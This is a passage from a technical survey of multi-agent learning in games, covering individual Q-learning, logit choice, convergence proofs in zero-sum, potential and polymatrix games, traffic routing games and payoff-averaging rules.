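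The player from the earlier example, with values of 0.7 and 0.3 at τ = 0.25, chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.832 and 0.168. Dividing λ = 0.1 by these probabilities gives effective steps of 0.12 and 0.595. A payoff of 1 then raises the first action's value from 0.7 to 0.736, or the second's from 0.3 to 0.717. Without the division, the new values would be 0.73 and 0.37. A single payoff of 1 from the second action also lowers her probability of choosing the first from 0.83 to 0.48.

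On average, however, both values move at the same speed. She plays action a with probability β(a), so the average change in its value is

β(a) × (λ/β(a)) × (r(a) − Q(a)) = λ(r(a) − Q(a)),

where r(a) is the action's expected payoff. Without the division, the factor β(a) would remain, and the first action's value would close its gap about five times as fast as the second's.

Dividing the step by an action's probability gives the player no extra information about a rare action. If her probabilities are stable and λₙ = 1/n, she has played action a about nβ(a) times by round n. The effective step is then one divided by the number of plays, as in an ordinary average of the action's payoffs. With larger steps, the value of a rare action becomes erratic. In the lopsided Nash distributions of the matching game at τ = 0.25, for example, a player chooses one action about once in 48 rounds. If λ is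 0.01, each play of that action moves its value almost halfway to the latest payoff.

### The mean dynamics and the two-player results

Since every value moves at the same average speed, the mean dynamics are

dQᵢ(a)/dt = rᵢ(a, β₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(a),

where β₋ᵢ stands for the strategies that the other players derive from their own values. As in the two-timescales algorithm, the rest points are Nash distributions with correct action values, and the rule cannot converge to anything else.

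In two-player games, these equations are closely related to the smooth best response dynamics. Let πᵢ be a moving average of player i's strategies, with dπᵢ/dt = βᵢ − πᵢ, and let

gᵢ(a) = Qᵢ(a) − rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)

be the gap between her value for an action and what the action would earn against her opponent's average strategy. Her expected payoff is linear in her opponent's strategy, so rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) changes at the rate rᵢ(a, β₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ). Subtracting this from the equation for Qᵢ(a) leaves

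dgᵢ(a)/dt = −gᵢ(a),

and the gap shrinks like exp(−t). In the matching game, for instance, a player's two expected payoffs always sum to 1. The values 0.7 and 0.717 sum to 1.417, so they cannot both be right whatever her opponent does. Under the mean dynamics, the excess of 0.417 falls to about 0.15 after one unit of time.

Once the gaps have closed, each player's strategy is her smooth best response to her opponent's average strategy, and the averages follow the smooth best response dynamics. The Lyapunov functions for those dynamics then give convergence. Leslie and Collins prove that if the step sizes meet the two usual conditions and the values stay bounded, strategies converge with probability 1 to a Nash distribution in two-player zero-sum and partnership games. For partnership games, *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) adds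 the condition that there are at most countably many equilibria.

A single step size is enough because strategies respond to values immediately. In matching pennies, small deviations shrink at rate 1 at every temperature, whereas the two-timescales algorithm needs very different step sizes when the temperature is low.

Every update also contains fresh noise from the action and the payoff, and this noise does not fade as long as the probabilities stay away from zero. Pemantle's argument against convergence to unstable points therefore applies more directly here than to the two-timescales algorithm.

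Individual Q-learning also fails to converge in games where the smooth best response dynamics fail to converge. One example is a two-player game with three actions per player, which Lloyd Shapley constructed in 1964 to show that fictitious play need not converge. When Leslie simulated this game at τ = 0.1, the strategies of individual Q-learners settled into a cycle. The strategies converged when the two players learned at different speeds.

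### Whether the values stay bounded

The assumption of bounded values matters because the update can push values far outside the range of payoffs. When β(a) is smaller than λ, the effective step is larger than 1 and the new value overshoots the payoff. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a player has values of 0.9 and 0.1, with τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. She chooses the second action about once in 3,000 rounds, and the effective step is then about 298. A payoff of 1 raises the action's value to 268, and a payoff of 0 lowers it to about −30.

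The large positive value corrects itself, because she then plays the action in practically every round. If λ stays at 0.1, the value is back near the true range after about 50 rounds. The negative value is a more serious problem, because she now chooses the action with a probability of about 1 in 10^133 and so in practice never plays it again. The mean dynamics still pull the value back at the usual rate, but this average includes an enormous correction that she will almost certainly never make.

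Coucheney and colleagues argue that, because the probabilities can become arbitrarily small, the assumption behind the convergence result is hard to verify and convergence cannot be guaranteed. Their Algorithm 2 therefore updates strategies instead of values.

Leslie had already discussed the problem in his thesis. One of his remedies is to cap the common step size at the smallest of the players' current choice probabilities, so that no effective step exceeds 1. Another is random truncation, which resets the values whenever they leave a certain region and then enlarges the region. He reported no difficulties in practice and left boundedness as an assumption. Boundedness is still an assumption in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), which restates the 2005 theorem.

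Coucheney and colleagues considered a similar truncation with expanding bounds and concluded that it does not remove the original difficulty, because one would still have to prove that the estimates are bounded. Their criticism does not apply to a cap on the step. But Leslie's cap has a practical drawback, because it depends on other players' choice probabilities, which players who see only their own payoffs do not know.

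*Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (Donmez and Sayin, 2024) lets each player apply her own cap. Her effective step is the smaller of λₙ/β(a) and 1. The new value is then a weighted average of the old value and the payoff, so it stays within the range set by her payoffs and starting values. In the example above, a payoff of 1 sets the second action's value to 1, and a payoff of 0 sets it to 0.

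Because the values are bounded, every choice probability stays above a positive floor. λₙ eventually falls below that floor, and from then on the capped rule is identical to the original. With two actions, payoffs and starting values between 0 and 1, and λₙ = 1/n, this happens after at most 55 rounds at τ = 0.25 and about 22,000 rounds at τ = 0.1. The cap therefore does not affect the mean dynamics, and the convergence results hold without the assumption.

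Projection would also keep the values bounded, by moving any value that leaves a fixed interval back to its nearest end. Unlike the cap, it requires the player to know an interval that contains her expected payoffs.

Coucheney and colleagues' objection is correct for the original rule, but a small change, capping the steps, resolves it. The cap also extends the convergence result to every potential game, with any number of players. Coucheney and colleagues' proof for Algorithm 1 works in any potential game and requires only unbiased payoff estimates with bounded noise. Individual Q-learners with capped steps meet this requirement once the cap stops binding, so when all players use the rule, their strategies converge to the set of Nash distributions.

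### More than two players

The argument about gaps, by contrast, fails with three players. Suppose player 1's first action has payoff 1 if both opponents choose their own first actions and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is the product of two probabilities. If the opponents' average probabilities of choosing their first actions are close to 0, but both have just begun to choose them almost every time, player 1's value for the action initially rises at a rate close to 1. The product of the two averages barely changes at first because both factors are still small, so the values no longer track the payoffs against average strategies.

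In potential games, the strategy equation makes this argument unnecessary. Zero-sum games with three or more players are harder, because the zero-sum condition alone then constrains the game very little. For example, Shapley's game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs, but the first two players would still cycle.

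The gap argument still holds for polymatrix games. In these games, each player on a network plays a two-player game with every neighbour. She must use the same action in all of them, and her payoff is the sum of her payoffs from each. Each term of the sum depends on only one opponent's strategy, so expected payoffs change as they do in a two-player game, and the gaps again shrink like exp(−t).

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, studied polymatrix games in which the players' payoffs sum to zero, possibly after multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive weight wₖ. They work in continuous time with the strategy equation that Coucheney and colleagues derive from the entropy penalty, and each player k may have her own temperature Tₖ. To measure how far a strategy x is from a strategy p, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

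D(p‖x) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/x(a)),

which is zero only if the two are equal. If p is a Nash distribution and x the current profile, they show that

d/dt Σ wₖD(pₖ‖xₖ) = −Σ wₖTₖ[D(pₖ‖xₖ) + D(xₖ‖pₖ)].

The payoffs do not appear on the right-hand side because the effects of the players' movements on one another cancel across the whole network, as they do in a two-player zero-sum game. The divergence therefore falls to zero at a rate no slower than the lowest temperature, so there is only one Nash distribution, even though zero-sum network games can have a continuum of Nash equilibria with different payoffs.

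All the temperatures must be positive. Leonardos and colleagues point to network games in which play cycles when only some of the players explore.

Their result carries over to the mean dynamics of individual Q-learning. Under logit choice, a change in a value changes the logarithm of a probability by 1/τ times as much, so the strategies follow the same equation, but 1/τ times as fast. At this speed, the divergence falls at a rate of at least 1 at any temperature. If the players' temperatures differ, the proof still works after multiplying each player's weight by her temperature.

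A continuous-time result does not by itself cover players who learn from random payoffs. In 2017, *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* reported no convergence results for individual Q-learning with more than two players. Donmez and Sayin have since proved that the capped rule converges with probability 1 in zero-sum and potential polymatrix games.

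For zero-sum polymatrix games their Lyapunov function is

V = Σ [Wᵢ(Qᵢ) − τvᵢ(πᵢ) + ‖gᵢ‖],

where vᵢ is entropy, ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of player i's list of gaps, and Wᵢ(Qᵢ) is the largest value of Σ z(a)Qᵢ(a) + τvᵢ(z) over all her mixed strategies z. It is zero when the values are correct and all players are at their smooth best responses, and positive otherwise. Each Wᵢ changes at the rate rᵢ(β) − Σ βᵢ(a)Qᵢ(a), and the payoffs rᵢ(β) add up to zero across the players. Together with the concavity of entropy, this gives dV/dt ≤ −V, so V at least halves every 0.7 units of time.

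For potential games, the proof uses the earlier function L with its sign reversed, plus twice the sum of the lengths ‖gᵢ‖. It treats this function as continuously differentiable, but a length is not differentiable at zero, the value it takes at the rest points. The conclusion still holds because the gaps are zero at every rest point and what remains of the function there is smooth.

Outside these classes, a high temperature can ensure convergence without special structure. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) covers games with any number of players whose temperatures are high enough relative to an "influence bound", a bound on how strongly the others' actions can affect a player's payoffs. At such temperatures, however, play may end up far from any useful Nash equilibrium, as it does in the matching game once τ reaches 0.5.

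### Seeing some of the other players' actions

Donmez and Sayin also consider players who can observe some of their neighbours. Suppose player 1 sees the actions of player 2 but not those of player 3, and knows what each of her own actions earns against each action of player 2. She keeps a running average of player 2's actions and uses it to compute each of her actions' expected payoff against player 2. She learns the rest of each action's value from the payoffs she receives. If she receives 1.4 in a round and her game with player 2 contributed 1, she uses the remaining 0.4 to update her estimate of what the action she played earns against player 3, dividing the step by the probability with which she chose that action, as before.

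A player who sees all her neighbours follows smooth fictitious play, and a player who sees none is an individual Q-learner. The convergence theorem covers all the cases in between, including networks where some players see more than others. Seeing neighbours speeds up learning because the player can update the part of her payoff estimates that depends on them for all her actions in every round, not just the action she played.

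Donmez and Sayin simulated four players with three actions each at τ = 0.25. Every pair played a game with random payoffs, and each player could observe each other player with probability 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They ran 50 trials of a million rounds for each setting. Play approached a Nash distribution in all of them, fastest with full observation and slowest with none.

With full observation, play converged at similar speeds in zero-sum and potential games. With partial or no observation, play converged more slowly in the potential games, and players' estimates took longer to become accurate. Donmez and Sayin link this to lower exploration, because strategies in the potential games ended up less mixed. This fits the update rule, since dividing by the choice probability equalises how fast the values update on average, but a player who rarely tries an action still has few observations of it.

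### Games with states and memory

Individual Q-learning has also been extended to stochastic games, in which the players' actions affect which game they face next. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* describes a two-player version in which each player keeps separate action values for each state. To the payoff she has just received, she adds her estimate of the next state's value, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. She updates her state-value estimates more slowly than her action values, so that the game in each state changes little while she learns to play it.

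In zero-sum stochastic games, if the values stay bounded, the error in these estimates is eventually no larger than a constant times the temperature τ. The constant grows quickly as γ approaches 1. With two actions per player, it is about 14 for γ = 0.5 and about 290 for γ = 0.9, so the guarantee is weak for patient players unless τ is very small.

A state can also record past play, which changes what Q-learners can achieve even when the game stays the same. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, individual Q-learners without memory end up confessing with probability 0.98 at τ = 0.25. By the folk theorem of repeated games, patient players who remember past rounds can sustain joint silence by threatening to punish a confession. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) connects this theorem to Q-learning by giving each player a value for every action after every recorded history.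 It proves that such learners can, with probability close to 1, earn discounted payoffs close to those of a target strategy profile in the repeated game.

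## Averaging past payoffs and choosing by logit: the traffic game

Cominetti and colleagues study a simpler rule, which differs from individual Q-learning only in that the player does not divide by her choice probability. After playing action a and receiving R, she sets

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λₙ(R − Q(a)),

leaves her other values unchanged and draws her next action by logit choice. The step sizes meet the two usual conditions. Cominetti and colleagues write βᵢ for 1/τᵢ.

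Leaving out the division keeps the values bounded and every choice probability above a positive floor, without any cap on the steps. It also means the player doesn't need to know her own choice probabilities. This fits the interpretation of logit choice as plain maximisation with fluctuating perceptions, in which players don't compute probabilities.

The drawback is that the values of rarely played actions change slowly, which makes convergence harder to prove.

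### Values that learn at different speeds

As in the two-timescales algorithm, a player updates an action's value only in the rounds in which she plays it, so the mean dynamics of the values are

dQᵢ(a)/dt = πᵢ(a)(rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(a)),

where each player's strategy is her logit response to her current values. In the two-timescales algorithm the strategies barely move while the values adjust, but here both move together.

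The rest points are again the Nash distributions with correct action values.

Away from the rest points, the unequal speeds can push a strategy in the wrong direction. Suppose two actions pay 0.7 and 0.3 on average, τ is 0.25, and the player starts with values of 1.7 and 1.3. Both values are too high by 1, so her strategy is already correct and gives the better action a probability of 0.83. But she plays that action more often, so its value falls faster, and her probability of choosing it drops to about 0.63 before recovering. If she divided her steps by her choice probabilities, her strategy would on average stay the same.

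The function L from the earlier proofs depends only on the strategies. In this example it starts at its maximum and then falls, so it is not a Lyapunov function for this rule. Similarly, when Cominetti and colleagues simulated their traffic game, neither L nor the potential U moved steadily in one direction at first, although both did later. The argument about gaps that covers two-player individual Q-learning also fails here, because it works only if all the values move at the same speed.

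### A contraction condition

Cominetti and colleagues instead look for conditions under which the players affect one another only weakly. The map C takes a list of everyone's action values to the payoffs those actions would earn on average if all players chose by logit from these values. A list that C leaves unchanged is a rest point. Suppose C is a contraction, meaning that whenever two lists differ by at most d in every entry, the resulting payoffs differ by at most ℓd, for some fixed ℓ below 1. Then C has exactly one rest point, Q*.

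Every solution converges to Q* because the largest error in any player's values, E, shrinks exponentially. Suppose player i's value for action a is too high by E. Because C is a contraction, the action's current expected payoff is at most ℓE above its payoff at Q*, and so at least (1 − ℓ)E below the player's value. The value therefore falls at a rate of at least πᵢ(a)(1 − ℓ)E. By the same argument, a value that is too low by E rises at least this fast. The choice probabilities stay above a positive constant, so these rates are always at least a fixed positive multiple of E.

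So Q* is a global attractor, and the random process converges to it with probability 1. The different speeds affect only how long this takes. The proof covers any number of players and doesn't require the game to be potential or zero-sum.

To check whether C is a contraction, Cominetti and colleagues use two numbers. The first, ω, is the largest sum of the opponents' βs that any player faces. The second, θ, is the most by which one opponent's change of action can alter the payoff of any given action. If no value changes by more than d, they show, the probabilities of opponent j change by at most 2βⱼd in total, and player i's expected payoffs change by at most θ times that amount. Adding up over the opponents gives ℓ = 2ωθ, so the rule converges whenever

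2ωθ < 1.

In the matching game, ω is 1/τ and θ is 1, so the test requires τ to be above 2. A direct estimate gives a lower threshold. If a player's two values each change by at most d, her log-odds change by at most 2d/τ, and her probability of choosing either action changes by at most a quarter of that, or d/(2τ). This probability is her opponent's expected payoff from the matching action, so ℓ is 1/(2τ) and C is a contraction for every τ above 0.5. No estimate can lower the threshold further, because the game has three Nash distributions when τ is below 0.5 and a contraction allows only one.

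The same improvement is possible in every finite game. As player j's values change, player i's expected payoff from an action changes at a rate of βⱼ times a covariance, taken over j's own mixed strategy. The covariance is between i's payoffs against each of j's actions and the changes in j's values. The payoffs span at most θ, so their standard deviation is at most θ/2. The changes lie between −d and d, so theirs is at most d. The covariance therefore cannot exceed θd/2, which gives ℓ = ωθ/2 and the condition

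ωθ < 2.

This condition allows a β four times as large as the original test does, but it still excludes the temperatures at which players could learn to coordinate. In the matching game, the condition holds only when the players match half the time. Any game with two strict Nash equilibria has at least two Nash distributions when τ is low enough, so C cannot be a contraction at those temperatures.

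### Drivers on parallel routes

Cominetti and colleagues apply the rule to N drivers who each choose one of several parallel routes every day. The average travel time on a route depends only on how many drivers use it and never falls as that number rises. Actual travel times may vary randomly around this average. A driver's payoff is minus her travel time.

Parallel routes can represent more than a choice of road. For example, if drivers also choose when to leave, each combination of road and departure time can be a separate route.

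This is a potential game, as the economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 for a wider class of congestion games. If the drivers join their routes one at a time, and we add up the travel time each finds on her route as she joins, the potential U is minus the total. For example, a route that takes 10 minutes for one driver and 15 for two contributes 25 minutes to the total when two drivers use it. When one of them switches to another route, the total loses the last entry for her old route, 15 minutes, which is the travel time she gives up, and gains her new travel time. The change in U therefore equals the change in her payoff.

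Let δ be the largest delay that one more driver can add to any route. A driver's expected time on a route depends on each other driver only through that driver's probability of taking the same route, and a change in this probability has at most δ times as large an effect. With logit choice, driver j's probability of taking a route changes by at most βⱼd/2 when her values change by at most d. So ℓ is ωδ/2, and Cominetti and colleagues conclude that the rule converges with probability 1 if

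ωδ < 2.

This condition becomes stricter as drivers are added, because ω is a sum over drivers. With 11 identical drivers and δ equal to one minute, ω is 10β, so β must be below 0.2. At β = 0.2, a driver chooses between two routes almost at random. If she believes that one is a minute faster, she takes it with probability 0.55, compared with 0.88 at β = 2.

The equilibrium itself stays unique at much higher values of β. In a potential game, the Nash distributions are the critical points of L, which is the potential plus the players' entropy terms. Congestion adds at most δ to the curvature of L in any direction, while the entropy terms subtract at least 1/β, where β is now the highest of the drivers' βs. If βδ < 1, L is therefore strictly concave and has only one critical point. Cominetti and colleagues relax the condition to βδ < 2 if each additional driver adds the same delay to a given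 route or if all drivers have the same β.

| Result | Condition | With 11 identical drivers and δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence with probability 1, by the original general test | 2ωθ < 1 | β < 0.05 |
| Convergence with probability 1, by the traffic test | ωδ < 2 | β < 0.2 |
| Unique equilibrium, whatever the drivers' βs | βδ < 1 | β < 1 |
| Unique equilibrium with identical drivers | βδ < 2 | β < 2 |

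A unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee convergence, because L can fall along solutions of the mean dynamics. For β between 0.2 and 2, there is no proof that the simple averaging rule converges with probability 1. Such convergence is proven if drivers divide their steps by their choice probabilities and cap the steps, because that rule converges to Nash distributions in every potential game.

### What changes when the drivers are identical

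With identical drivers, there is exactly one equilibrium in which all of them use the same strategy, whatever the value of β. If there were two, some routes would be slower in the second than in the first. Routes slow down only when each driver uses them more, so the total probability of these routes would have to be higher in the second equilibrium. But the other routes would be no slower than before, so under logit choice the same total would have to be lower, which is a contradiction.

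If βδ < 2, identical drivers cannot have different route probabilities at an equilibrium either. Two identical drivers face the same traffic except for each other, so their expected times on a route differ by at most δ times the difference between their probabilities of using it. Under logit choice, this is at most βδ/2 times D, the largest difference between their values. At an equilibrium the values are minus the expected times, so D ≤ (βδ/2)D. Since βδ/2 < 1, D must be zero, and the two drivers use each route with the same probability.

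Cominetti and colleagues prove that under the same condition, the symmetric equilibrium attracts all solutions that start near it. In their extensive simulations, solutions from other starting points also always converged to it, and they conjecture that it is a global attractor. Their local result is too weak to prove that the random process converges with probability 1.

An example with two identical routes shows why the contraction test is much stricter than the condition for local stability. Suppose β = 1, each additional driver adds one minute to a route, and all 11 drivers wrongly believe that route A is slightly slower than route B, by w minutes. Each driver becomes slightly more likely to choose B, so for any one driver, the other ten make A about 5w minutes faster than B. If all the drivers replaced their estimates with the true times at once, the error would change sign and grow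 fivefold, whereas a contraction would shrink it. In the mean dynamics, however, the estimates move gradually, and the stronger correction only brings the shared error to zero sooner.

Differences between drivers can destabilise the symmetric equilibrium more easily. If one driver leans towards A and another towards B, each makes the other's preferred route more attractive. In this example, these differences grow when βδ exceeds 2, regardless of the number of drivers. The equilibrium then becomes unstable, and the drivers start to specialise.

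Cominetti and colleagues cite John Duffy and Ed Hopkins, whose results apply to two routes on which each additional driver adds the same delay. Duffy and Hopkins proved that proportional reinforcement leads identical players to a pure Nash equilibrium, and that a logit rule leads close to one when there is little noise. The logit rule, however, requires players to have more information about the others' moves. Cominetti and colleagues suggest that a planner could use tolls or deliberate delays to steer drivers towards a better equilibrium, but they do not work out how.

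### Two drivers and two routes

Dumett and Cominetti (2018), in *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games*, give a complete account of the mean dynamics for two drivers and two routes, including at low temperatures. Let D be the delay that a second driver adds to one route plus the delay that she adds to the other, and let p₁ and p₂ be the drivers' probabilities of taking the first route. An equilibrium is stable exactly when

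β₁β₂D²p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂) < 1.

The left-hand side measures how much a disturbance grows or shrinks once both drivers have responded to it. If driver 2's log-odds rise by a small amount, her probability rises by p₂(1 − p₂) times that amount. The difference between the two routes' expected times for driver 1 then changes by D times the change in her probability, and driver 1's log-odds change by β₁ times the change in that difference. Driver 2's response to driver 1 gives the remaining factors. The condition does not depend on how fast the drivers update their values.

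Since p(1 − p) is at most one quarter, every equilibrium is stable if β₁β₂D² is below 16. For larger values, Dumett and Cominetti show that there may be one, two or three equilibria. When there are three, the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. Two equilibria occur in the borderline case where the middle equilibrium merges with one of the others.

They also prove that solutions converge to an equilibrium from almost all starting points. Suppose driver 1 comes to see the first route as slower and the second as faster. She tends to move to the second route, so driver 2 comes to see that route as slower and the first as faster. Driver 2 then tends to move to the first route, which reinforces driver 1's change. Mathematicians call a system monotone when its variables consistently reinforce each other's changes in this way. In a monotone system, no cycle can attract the solutions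 around it, and almost all bounded solutions converge if there are finitely many rest points.

The matching game becomes a traffic game of this kind if we swap the names of one player's actions. The two players then want to choose different routes, and each adds a delay of 1 when they choose the same one. D is 2, so the uniform Nash distribution loses its stability when β rises above 2, which is when τ falls below 0.5. Below that temperature, solutions of the mean dynamics converge from almost all starting points to one of the two lopsided Nash distributions. The averaging rule can therefore lead players to coordinate, even though the contraction condition fails at exactly those temperatures.

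When the routes are unequal, identical drivers start to behave differently only at a higher β. Bravo (2011), in *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games*, gives an example in which each route takes 1 minute for a single driver, while two drivers need 2 minutes on the first route and 3 on the second. The contraction condition holds for β below 1, and Bravo reports a unique equilibrium up to 0.99. Under Dumett and Cominetti's condition, the symmetric equilibrium stays unique and stable up to about 1.37. At that value, each driver takes the first route with probability 0.58, compared with two thirds in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and the average journey takes about 1.7 minutes. At β = 4, one driver takes the first route practically every day and the other takes it about once in 55 days, so both need about 1.02 minutes on average.

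Dumett and Cominetti also express the threshold for identical drivers in terms of the travel times. For each route, add the time for one driver to the time for two, and let q be the difference between the routes' totals divided by D. With x = 4/(βD), the symmetric equilibrium is unstable when βD is above 4 and

|q| < x artanh √(1 − x) + √(1 − x),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. (The inequality in their Proposition 3 points the wrong way.) The right-hand side rises from 0 to 1 as βD rises from 4 to infinity. In Bravo's example, |q| is one third. If |q| is 1 or more, one route is never slower than the other, even when only the faster one is crowded, and the symmetric equilibrium is stable at every temperature.

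These results concern the differential equation. In the random process, play converges to each stable equilibrium with positive probability, but Dumett and Cominetti do not show that it converges with probability 1 when there are several. They expect the general case, with more drivers and routes, to be much harder. In their simulations with more drivers, play still converged to an equilibrium when the drivers were identical. At high β, the drivers formed groups whose members had identical estimates, and the group sizes were the same in every equilibrium reached. They have no explanation for this pattern.

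### Averaging by the number of plays

With steps of 1/n, the simple rule gives little weight to new information about a rarely chosen action. If a player chooses an action once every 48 rounds, her hundredth observation of its payoff comes around round 4,800 and gets a weight of 1/4,800. An ordinary average of the action's payoffs would give it a weight of 1/100.

Bravo studies players who use the ordinary average. Each of them counts how often she has played every action. When she plays a for the k-th time, she sets

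Q(a) ← Q(a) + (R − Q(a))/k.

She still chooses by logit and needs to know only her own actions and payoffs. The step never exceeds 1, so the values again stay bounded.

The step sizes are now random, because they depend on the player's past choices, and they differ between players and between actions. The standard theory requires a step size that is fixed in advance and common to all. Bravo solves this problem by adding the frequencies of play to the state of the process. If f(a) is the share of the first n rounds in which the player chose a, she has played it nf(a) times, so her step is close to 1/n times 1/f(a). The factor 1/n serves as the common step size, and 1/f(a) becomes part of the average motion:

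dQᵢ(a)/dt = (πᵢ(a)/fᵢ(a))(rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(a))

dfᵢ(a)/dt = πᵢ(a) − fᵢ(a).

Every choice probability stays above a positive floor, and Bravo proves that in the long run each frequency does too, with probability 1, so the rule does not end up dividing by frequencies that approach zero. At a rest point the frequencies equal the choice probabilities, so the factor πᵢ(a)/fᵢ(a) is 1, and near that point all values adjust at the same speed. The speeds can differ while strategies are still changing.

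If C is a contraction, this rule has a Lyapunov function: the largest error in the values or a suitable fraction of the largest error in the frequencies, whichever is greater. Bravo concludes that play converges with probability 1 to the unique Nash distribution when 2ωθ < 1. Since the proof needs only a contraction, the tighter estimate extends this result to ωθ < 2, including games where 2ωθ is between 1 and 2, for which Bravo proves only that play converges with positive probability.

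### How much faster the counting rule is

Bravo compares the two rules, using steps of 1/n in the original, and shows that the original is often slower when 2ωθ < 1. Near the rest point, the original rule has one rate of decay for each action of each player. Because each player's choice probabilities sum to 1, these rates add up to the number of players, so the slowest is at most 1 divided by the average number of actions per player. An error that decays at rate s in the mean dynamics shrinks like n^(−s). With three actions per player, the error under the original rule therefore cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/3).

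Under the counting rule, all the rates are above one half, so noise in the averages limits how fast the error shrinks. It shrinks almost like n^(−1/2), as in ordinary statistical sampling. In a game with three actions per player at β = 0.4, Bravo found a slowest rate of about 0.3 for the original rule. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 1,600 times as many rounds under the original rule and about 100 times as many under the counting rule.

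The difference is extreme when some actions are rarely played. In a lopsided Nash distribution of the matching game at τ = 0.25, the slowest rate under the original rule is about 0.02, so with steps of 1/n, reducing the error tenfold would take more than 10^50 times as many rounds.

Larger steps can remove much of this disadvantage. With steps of n^(−0.6), which the original rule also allows, the average error in the same example would fall tenfold within about 16,000 rounds, although more noise would remain. Bravo notes that steps of c/n would let the original rule match the counting rule's rate if c were large enough, but how large depends on the game, and the players would have to know this in advance. The counting rule adjusts the step for each action without this knowledge.

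### Convergence with positive probability

Play can converge to a stable Nash distribution only if it has some chance of coming close to it. Bravo proves that play under the counting rule always has this chance. Every action keeps a positive probability, so any finite sequence of play can occur, including one in which the players choose each combination of actions about as often as the Nash distribution prescribes. Their average payoffs, and so their values, would then be close to the correct ones. The players can reach such a state after any number of rounds, and from there the process has a positive probability of converging to the Nash distribution.

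For the traffic game with identical drivers, Bravo uses this result to show that the learning process converges to the symmetric equilibrium with positive probability if βδ < 1, for any number of drivers. Cominetti and colleagues' weaker condition, βδ < 2, is also sufficient. Near the equilibrium, deviations shared by all drivers shrink at a rate of at least 1 under the counting rule, and differences between drivers shrink at a rate of at least 1 − βδ/2.

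The result also applies to matching pennies. Small deviations from even mixing shrink at rate 1, as they do under individual Q-learning, so play under the counting rule converges to the Nash distribution with positive probability, however low τ is.

### Games in which convergence has probability zero

Bravo's examples of failure are symmetric two-player games in which all of a player's actions earn the same amount against an opponent who mixes evenly. Even mixing by both players is then a Nash distribution at every temperature. Bravo proves that if the diagonal of the payoff table has a different sum from each row, this Nash distribution becomes unstable when β is large enough. Because the players keep choosing every action, the noise in the unstable direction doesn't fade, and the probability of converging to even mixing is zero.

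Rock–scissors–paper is an example if a win pays a, a loss costs b and a tie pays nothing, with a different from b. Linearising the mean dynamics around even mixing gives a largest growth rate of

β|a − b|/6 − 1,

so even mixing is unstable when β|a − b| is above 6. In the ordinary zero-sum version, a equals b and even mixing is stable at every temperature. With a = 1 and b = 0 the game has the structure of Shapley's example, and even mixing is unstable when τ is below about 0.17. This fits the cycle in Leslie's simulation of individual Q-learning at τ = 0.1.

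Bravo gives the threshold in the last example as β = 3, but the paper's formula for the linearised equation gives 6. Bravo also plots a simulation at β = 4 and suggests that the strategies approach a cycle while the frequencies of play converge to one third each. These cannot both be true in the long run, because the equation for the frequencies implies that fᵢ can stay constant only if πᵢ does. Solutions spiral towards even mixing at β = 4 if they start near it, completing one turn each time the number of rounds grows about 230-fold. Even a long simulation would therefore show only a few swings, which are easy to mistake for a permanent cycle.

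### Strict equilibria and players who never adapt

At low temperatures, play may converge even where C is far from a contraction overall. Funai (2023), in *Stochastic adaptive learning with committed players in games with strict Nash equilibria*, proves this for two-player games and a class of rules that includes Cominetti and colleagues'. If τ is low enough, each strict Nash equilibrium has a Nash distribution close to it, and play converges to each of these distributions with positive probability.

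Logit choice responds very little to small changes in values when one action is clearly better. In the matching game, a player's probability p of choosing an action changes by p(1 − p)/τ times any small change in the difference between her two actions' values. At τ = 0.25 this factor is 1 at the uniform Nash distribution but only 0.08 at a lopsided one. C therefore behaves like a contraction near a strict equilibrium, and chance can bring the players there from anywhere. The theorem doesn't rule out play that never settles.

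Funai also asks how players could be certain to reach one particular equilibrium. He adds committed players, who never change their strategy, to a population of learners who cannot tell which players are committed. For example, two people passing on a narrow street avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. Local residents always keep to the same side. If each newcomer meets residents more than half the time and the temperature is low enough, the newcomers learn the local rule with probability 1.

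The threshold of one half comes from comparing a newcomer's two actions in the worst case. If she meets residents more than half the time, following their rule is better whatever the other newcomers do, even if they always do the opposite. The threshold changes with the payoffs. Suppose both players get 2 if they both choose L and 4 if they both choose R, while a player who chooses L against R gets 3 and the other gets 0. If residents play L, newcomers are certain to learn it when they meet other newcomers less than two thirds of the time. For R, the limit is only one third, although both players get more when they both choose R.

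Unlike the learners in Cominetti and colleagues and in Bravo, these learners also see what their other action would have earned after each encounter, and they update both values. Funai relies on this to prove convergence with probability 1. For learners who see only the payoff they received, he proves convergence only with positive probability.

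## Players who learn at different speeds or by different rules

Apart from Funai's committed players, most of the players discussed so far learn by the same rule and at the same speed. In two well-known games, players who all learn alike fail to converge at low temperatures, but they can converge if some learn much faster than others.

### Two games in which identical learners fail

James Jordan introduced a three-player version of matching pennies in 1993. Player 1 gets 1 if she matches player 2, player 2 gets 1 if she matches player 3, and player 3 gets 1 if she differs from player 1. Each player gets 0 otherwise. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to mix evenly, and under logit choice this is also the only Nash distribution at every temperature.

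Let xᵢ be player i's lean towards heads, her probability of heads minus her probability of tails. Near even mixing, a player's smooth best response multiplies the lean of the player she watches by k = 1/(2τ), so the smooth best response dynamics become

dx₁/dt = kx₂ − x₁, dx₂/dt = kx₃ − x₂, dx₃/dt = −kx₁ − x₃.

A deviation that grows at rate s must satisfy (s + 1)³ = −k³. One solution is −1 − k, and the other two are −1 + k(1 ± i√3)/2, with real part 1/(4τ) − 1. Mixing evenly is therefore unstable when τ is below 1/4.

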